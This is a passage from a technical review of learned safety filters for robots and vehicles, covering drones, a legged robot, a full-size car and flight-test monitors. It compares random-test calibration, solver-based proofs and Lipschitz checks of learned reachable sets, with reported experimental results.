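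Ordinary sensing errors have a similar effect. If the drone at 10 m/s overestimates its distance by 0.2 m and underestimates its speed by 0.2 m/s, the filter overestimates the value by 0.6 m, twice the network's error. Rollouts that start from exactly known states don't account for these sensing errors. An engineer can account for them by adding sensor noise to the rollouts or raising the takeover level. In Derajić's experiments with a ground robot, the learned value sometimes fell slightly below zero, possibly because of noise or model error. The robot did not collide, because the software treated obstacles as larger than they were.

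### A walking robot among new obstacles

New obstacles change the failure region, so a set calibrated for the old region no longer applies. Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, give the network a laser scan of the surroundings, so the value it outputs changes with the obstacles in view. They trained it on grid solutions for 1,000 random scenes, using a simple model with three state variables, and deployed it on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The software treats any difference between the model and the robot as a disturbance and estimates its size from the last few seconds of motion.

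Their calibration bounds the error in the network's value estimate but does not bound a policy's failures. They compared the network with grid solutions at ten million points and found the level δ that the network's overestimate exceeds in at most a fraction ε of cases. δ was 0.22 m for ε = 10%, 0.49 m for 1% and 0.99 m for 0.1%. They used 0.49 m as a compromise between caution and performance. The ten million points came from only 100 scenes, so the guarantee is precise for those scenes but much less informative about a new one.

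The simulations covered different combinations of robot load and floor friction, with 100 runs of each. The table gives the collision rate and the average speed of successful runs.

| Normal controller | No filter | Filter without shift | Filter with 0.49 m shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agile controller | 25%, 2.10 m/s | 19%, 1.70 m/s | 9%, 1.22 m/s |
| Planner that avoids obstacles | 28%, 1.36 m/s | 9%, 1.21 m/s | 0%, 0.97 m/s |
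| Planner that ignores obstacles | 80%, 1.70 m/s | 55%, 1.32 m/s | 8%, 1.04 m/s |

The shift made a large difference in all three cases, but it slowed the robot. Collision rates of 8% and 9% also show that an ε of 1% is a poor guide to the risk over a whole run.

On the real robot, Lin and colleagues tried five controllers, ten times each, in a maze of walls and round obstacles. Without the filter, 31 of the 50 runs ended in a collision, compared with one when the filter was on. When they laid an oil-soaked tarp in front of the first obstacle, collisions rose to 48 without the filter and nine with it. This may be partly because the disturbance estimate lags when the floor suddenly changes, a weakness they acknowledge. They also state that the calibration guarantee does not extend from the validation data to the real world. In narrow corridors the calibrated filter was too cautious to be useful,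 so they used the network without the shift and ignored laser readings outside a quarter-circle in front of the robot.

### A car near the limit of its grip

Sahin and colleagues' network is for a car modelled with eight state variables. Its inputs include the track boundaries ahead and the tyres' friction coefficient, so one network can serve many tracks and surfaces. In simulations on 11 tracks not used in training, it kept the car on the track in all 30 runs at each of six friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0.

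These results are for a filter given the correct grip value. Sahin and colleagues also tested it with wrong values, and errors of about 0.10 caused no violations. At a true grip of 0.92, an estimate 0.20 too high caused violations in 43% of runs, and one 0.20 too low in 40%. Underestimating grip is therefore not reliably safe, because commands meant for a slippery surface can take the car off the track when it has more grip than estimated. On slippery surfaces, overestimates were much worse than underestimates. At a true grip of 0.72, an estimate of 0.92 led to violations in 73% of runs, compared with 17% for an estimate of 0.52.

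In the hardware tests, a professional driver tried to steer a full-size electric car out of a marked corridor on dry pavement, reaching 20.8 m/s and accelerations of about 1 g. The filter changed the driver's command 84% of the time. When the learned value was near zero, it changed the command 99% of the time and often reversed the steering. The car stayed inside the corridor in every session, even when the filter used a grip value of 0.80, 0.85 or 1.00 instead of the measured 0.92. Sahin and colleagues did not test the car with the larger grip errors that caused failures in simulation.

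The paper describes the learned set as uncertified, and no ε applies to it. The safety condition covers only the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel can leave the corridor while the car still counts as contained. An autonomous controller drove a further 50 timed laps on two courses, totalling 16.5 minutes, again without leaving the corridor. By the rule for failure-free hours, these laps show only that the car would leave the corridor fewer than 11 times an hour, at 95% confidence. The tests do provide evidence that the filter can work with an inaccurate model, because the car's measured acceleration limits differed from the model's by up to 3.2 m/s².

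### A monitor for flight tests

When no trusted safe controller exists, a calibrated model can at least warn the pilot. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for pilots who test aircraft with uncertain handling. In the paper's example, the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A run is unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor should warn the pilot at least a quarter of a second before that.

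The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and checks whether that state is closer to states from earlier unsafe runs or safe ones. Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold so that, on average over calibration samples, the monitor misses at most a fraction ε of the runs that become unsafe. Feldman and colleagues used 50 unsafe runs for calibration, so ε cannot go below about 2%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 99 unsafe runs. They calibrated ten monitors and tested each on 500 new runs, and the average miss rate stayed below ε. All runs were simulated using a linear model with three state variables.

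Here ε is a fraction of the unsafe runs, not of the states in a claimed set. If one manoeuvre in 100 becomes unsafe and ε is 10%, about one in 1,000 becomes unsafe without a timely warning. The guarantee covers only the warning, not whether a pilot can still recover the aircraft in a quarter of a second. That is a reachability question, and answering it would require a model of the pilot's reaction time as well as of the aircraft.

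## Proving a learned set correct without random samples

A guarantee from random tests always allows for some false-safe states, and a safety filter can bring a vehicle close to them on every approach. A proof that covers every state of the model rules out false-safe states in that model. It can also cover the worst disturbance, which random simulations are likely to miss. But engineers have to describe the vehicle in formulas that a solver can handle. The work described here has proved whole learned sets correct only for systems with up to six state variables.

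### From equation error to a safe margin

DeepReach's training loss averages the equation error over random states, and one-sided training also checks its conditions only at samples. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, use a solver to bound the largest error anywhere in a region. They write the equation as

∂V/∂τ = min{0, H},

where τ is the time remaining and H is the fastest rate at which the control can raise V against the worst disturbance. The minimum is there because a longer horizon can never improve the closest approach to failure. For a learned value W, the solver has to prove two bounds:

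- With no time left, W differs from l(x) by at most ε₁.
- At every state and time, ∂W/∂τ differs from min{0, H} by at most ε₂.

Here ε₁ is an error in the value and ε₂ is an error in its rate of change; neither is a violation rate. The theorem then bounds the difference between W and the true value by ε₁ + ε₂τ. The proof of the half that matters for safety follows the argument for one-sided training, but allows for errors. W can exceed l by up to ε₁ + ε₂τ, an allowance that shrinks by ε₂ per second as time runs out. During a run of the induced policy, W can fall by up to ε₂ per second, but the shrinking allowance offsets this fall, so l never drops more than ε₁ + ε₂τ below the starting value of W.

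Every state with a learned value above ε₁ + ε₂τ is therefore safe, and the induced policy keeps the system safe from that state if the policy can update continuously. The bounds must hold at every state along the run, so the argument doesn't cover runs that leave the region the solver checked.

The margin is cautious because it is calculated as if the error were at its largest at every moment. If the drone's network were exact but the solver could prove only ε₂ = 0.15 m/s, the two-second margin would still be 0.3 m and would remove 1.8% of the safe set.

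### Searching for a counterexample

Solanki and colleagues use dReal, a program that decides whether any values of the variables can satisfy a set of formulas. The loop has four steps:

1. Train the network until its errors at random samples are below the chosen limits.
2. Ask dReal for a state and time at which an error exceeds its limit.
3. If dReal finds one, train again with 10% of the samples near it, and return to step 2.
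4. If dReal proves that there is none, lower the limits by 10% and repeat.

Because dReal allows a small numerical tolerance, a counterexample may be a false alarm. Its answer that none exists is reliable.

The paper reports times for one system, a double integrator whose two state variables are position and velocity and whose control sets the acceleration. The network has one hidden layer of 16 units, and the horizon is one second.

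| Limit on the error in the value | Training time | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 837 s | 1,367 s | proved |
| 0.27 | none | 22 s | counterexample |
| 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | proved |
| 0.243 | none | 5,537 s | proved |
| 0.219 | none | 237 s | counterexample |

Further training could not bring the error below 0.219, so 0.243 is the best proved margin. The solver ran for 2.75 hours in total, compared with 17 minutes of training. The margin is also large. The value in this example starts as a squared distance minus 0.5, so a shift of 0.243 would expand a circle of radius 0.71 to a radius of 0.86, increasing its area by almost half. Solanki and colleagues say the practical limit is the size of network that dReal can handle.

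A larger network may not be enough where the true value has a crease. Suppose a drone flies at 1 m/s toward a thin post and can slide sideways at up to 1 m/s. When the post is straight ahead, passing on the left is as good as passing on the right, and the true value has a crease. A smooth network has to round off this crease, and where the network's sideways slope is zero, the equation error is about 0.7 m/s, however narrow the rounded strip is. Over two seconds, this adds 1.4 m to the proved margin, even if the learned value is only millimetres off.

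### Proving that the vehicle never leaves the set

A set can be safe without the learned value being accurate. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, prove two simpler conditions for a fixed policy:

- Every claimed state meets the constraints.
- From every claimed state, the policy's next state is also in the claimed set.

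If both conditions hold, the vehicle stays safe indefinitely. For the drone, the set of states more than 5 m from the wall meets the first condition but not the second, because a drone 5.1 m from the wall and flying toward it at 10 m/s is about 4.1 m away a tenth of a second later, even under full braking.

The networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input (off) and return a positive input unchanged (on). Once the solver fixes which units are on, the whole network is a linear formula and easy to check. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. The second condition involves 192 units because it uses the 64-unit value network twice, with a 64-unit model of the dynamics in between. The mixed-integer linear programming solver saves time by ruling out many patterns at once.

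Training has three stages:

1. **Pre-training** fits the value network to random states. An extra penalty discourages neighbouring states from switching different units on, which reduces the number of linear pieces the solver must check.
2. **Adversarial training** searches for counterexamples in batches of 1,000 by following slopes along the set's boundary, then retrains on them. To stop the set from shrinking too far, it also adds states that meet the constraints and enter the set in one step.
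3. **Verification-guided training** starts when that search finds nothing more. The solver either proves both conditions or returns a counterexample, which sends the network back to the second stage.

Yang and colleagues obtained proofs for all nine test systems. Recovery in the table is the share of the states from which the fixed policy stays safe for 100 steps. A better policy might keep more states safe.

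| System | State variables | Retraining | Final proof | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 31 s | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Unicycle near an obstacle | 3 | 175 s | 11.6 s | 91% |
| Planar quadrotor | 4 | 55 s | 2.9 s | 91% |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 83 s | 171.5 s | 40% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 311.9 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 5.5 s | 40% |

The difficulty depends only partly on the number of variables. The robot arm has the most variables, but its dynamics are linear, and the final proof took seconds. The training methods matter at least as much. Without the penalty on linear pieces, the quadrotor case exceeded a two-hour limit, and without the step that adds states back, the arm's claimed set shrank until it was empty. Yang and colleagues also warn that the loop may never find a proof, even when a suitable set exists.

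Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, improved the search for counterexamples. They train decision trees to divide the state space into boxes and identify those where the conditions fail, then draw training states from throughout those boxes. The mixed-integer solver still supplies the proof. In their comparison, average recovery for the robot arm rose from 49% to 70%, and total time fell from 2.2 hours to 29 minutes. For the cart with a pole, recovery stayed at about 45% because boxes fit the curved boundary of the set poorly. They also proved a set for a small racing car with four state variables, for which the earlier method found no proof in 150 minutes. The new method is still limited to six state variables.

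### Extending one run to its neighbours

A single simulated run can also prove a whole neighbourhood safe if nearby runs cannot drift too far from it. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, use this idea for reach-avoid tasks. They simulate the learned policy once from a state, without disturbances, and record its controls. Then they bound how far any other run with the same controls can stray:

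drift after t steps ≤ Lᵗ · r + (1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) · L_d · D.

Here r is the radius of the ball of starting states, D is the largest disturbance, and L and L_d are Lipschitz constants, which limit how much one step can magnify a difference in state or disturbance. If the recorded run reaches the target and meets its constraints, both by a margin larger than this drift, every state in the ball is in the reach-avoid set.

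In the drone and wall example, L is about 1.05 if each step lasts 0.1 s and a metre counts the same as a metre per second. Stopping from 10 m/s takes 20 steps, during which a radius of 0.1 grows to 0.27. So if a run stops 0.3 m from the wall, the whole ball is safe. A push of up to 0.1 m/s² adds 0.34 m to the bound, although it can move the drone only 0.2 m in those two seconds. Li and colleagues give a tighter but slower check, which solves a series of convex optimisation problems. Both checks are fast enough to run ten times a second.

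Certifying a set in advance means covering it with balls. The table shows how many balls of radius 0.1 are needed to cover a box one unit wide in every variable. The middle columns give the number on a simple grid and a lower bound for any arrangement, which is the volume of the box divided by the volume of one ball.

| State variables | Balls on a grid | Minimum | Grid time at 0.1 s per ball |
|---|---|---|---|
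| 2 | 64 | 32 | 6 seconds |
| 3 | 729 | 239 | 73 seconds |
| 6 | 4.8 million | 194,000 | 5.6 days |
| 12 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 7.5 × 10¹¹ | 3.7 million years |

With twelve variables, even the minimum would take more than 2,000 years. Checking only the ball around the vehicle's current state avoids this growth because the work for one ball rises only polynomially with the number of variables. On a version of the same drone race, Smith and colleagues' local search needs 158 runs per ball and allows a violation rate of 10%. The Lipschitz check needs one run and allows no violations, but it requires knowing L, L_d and D.

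In simulations of the twelve-variable race, Li and colleagues' policy succeeded from 88.9% of random states in the learned set and 100% of those in the certified set. For a ten-variable highway problem, the figures were 99.2% and 100%.

### What recent papers have certified

Some papers call a theorem "certified" when they have proved its conditions only in a small example. Gim, Yang and Kim (2026), in *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations*, bound the probability that a randomly disturbed system ends in a target. Their theorem turns one-sided errors in the equation into an inner and an outer set. On a bounded region, it also requires conditions at the region's sides, because runs can leave the region. They complete the proof only for a system with one state variable. Their networks for three, four and ten variables are uncertified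 candidates, although one ten-variable network came within about 1% of a reference solution on the slices they tested. They state that the largest error found at sampled points is not enough for a certificate.

In a corollary headed "Certification", Givens and colleagues derive a level shift from the worst equation error. The same gap affects this shift, and they acknowledge that finitely many samples give only a probabilistic estimate of the error.

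Faster verifiers may help. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions of Lyapunov and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman* (2026) uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove error bounds for learned solutions to equations that describe stability and optimal cost, in about two minutes on one graphics processor. Higher dimensions remain challenging, according to the paper. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) works forward from a given starting set, enclosing every state that a vehicle with a neural controller can reach. This can prove that the starting set is safe, but it doesn't find the largest safe set.

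### Proof compared with random tests

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What it needs | Largest system | Space kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests, Lin and Bansal | all but a share ε of the claimed set, with confidence 1 − β | a simulator | 9 variables, 40 in later work | 74% of the learned set for three cars |
| Solanki and colleagues | every state and time in a region | formulas for the dynamics, a very small network | 2 variables | not reported |
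| Yang and colleagues | every claimed state, for unlimited time | a piecewise linear model, a fixed policy | 6 variables | 40% to 96% of the policy's safe set |
| Li and colleagues | every state in one ball, for all disturbances up to a limit | Lipschitz constants, a disturbance limit | 12 variables, one ball at a time | varies with the discount on later times |

The figures for space kept are fractions of different totals and come from different systems, so they don't show which method is more conservative. Random tests apply more widely, because they work with any number of variables and any size of network, but no finite number of them brings ε to zero.

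A proof is therefore most useful when the model has few variables and the vehicle will often reach the set's boundary, as with a car between two lane edges. For a drone with twelve variables, an engineer can use random tests to choose the claimed set and add a Lipschitz check of the current state in flight.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof applies to the model, which may differ even from the simulator. When the dynamics are nonlinear, Yang and colleagues replace them with a fitted network and prove the set safe for that network. They leave the network's fitting error to future work. The proof also doesn't cover the vehicle between the model's time steps.

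Clement and colleagues likewise assume that the fitted model is exact wherever the backup controller acts. Their racing-car model also treats the width of the free corridor as constant, although real obstacles change it. The proof covers the backup controller inside the claimed set, but that controller alone collided four times in five simulated runs with steering delay and sensing errors. The complete filter, which also brakes when the car is about to leave the set, had no collisions, but five runs are too few to establish a low collision rate. The filter also guided a real one-tenth-scale car around six obstacles on a new track.

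Hardware can fail in ways that no model of the motion includes. When Li and colleagues flew their drone race from 50 certified starting states, a few flights crashed because of low batteries or because natural light disrupted the motion-capture system. They excluded those crashes. When the batteries and motion capture worked properly, the drone overtook its rival from all 50 states.

A margin in the equation can allow for a limited mismatch between the model and the real vehicle. Givens and colleagues prove that if H − ∂W/∂τ is at least m everywhere in the model, and the real vehicle's H differs from the model's by at most m, the claimed set is safe for the real vehicle too. Suppose the drone's brakes deliver 4.5 m/s² instead of 5. At 10 m/s the value falls by 2 m for each extra metre per second, so the missing 0.5 m/s² changes H by 1 m/s. Keeping a margin of 1 m/s for two seconds can take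 away up to 2 m of safe distance, although the weaker brakes lengthen the stop by only 1.1 m. The engineer also has to know the largest possible mismatch, and measuring it requires tests of the real vehicle, which cover only a sample of its states.
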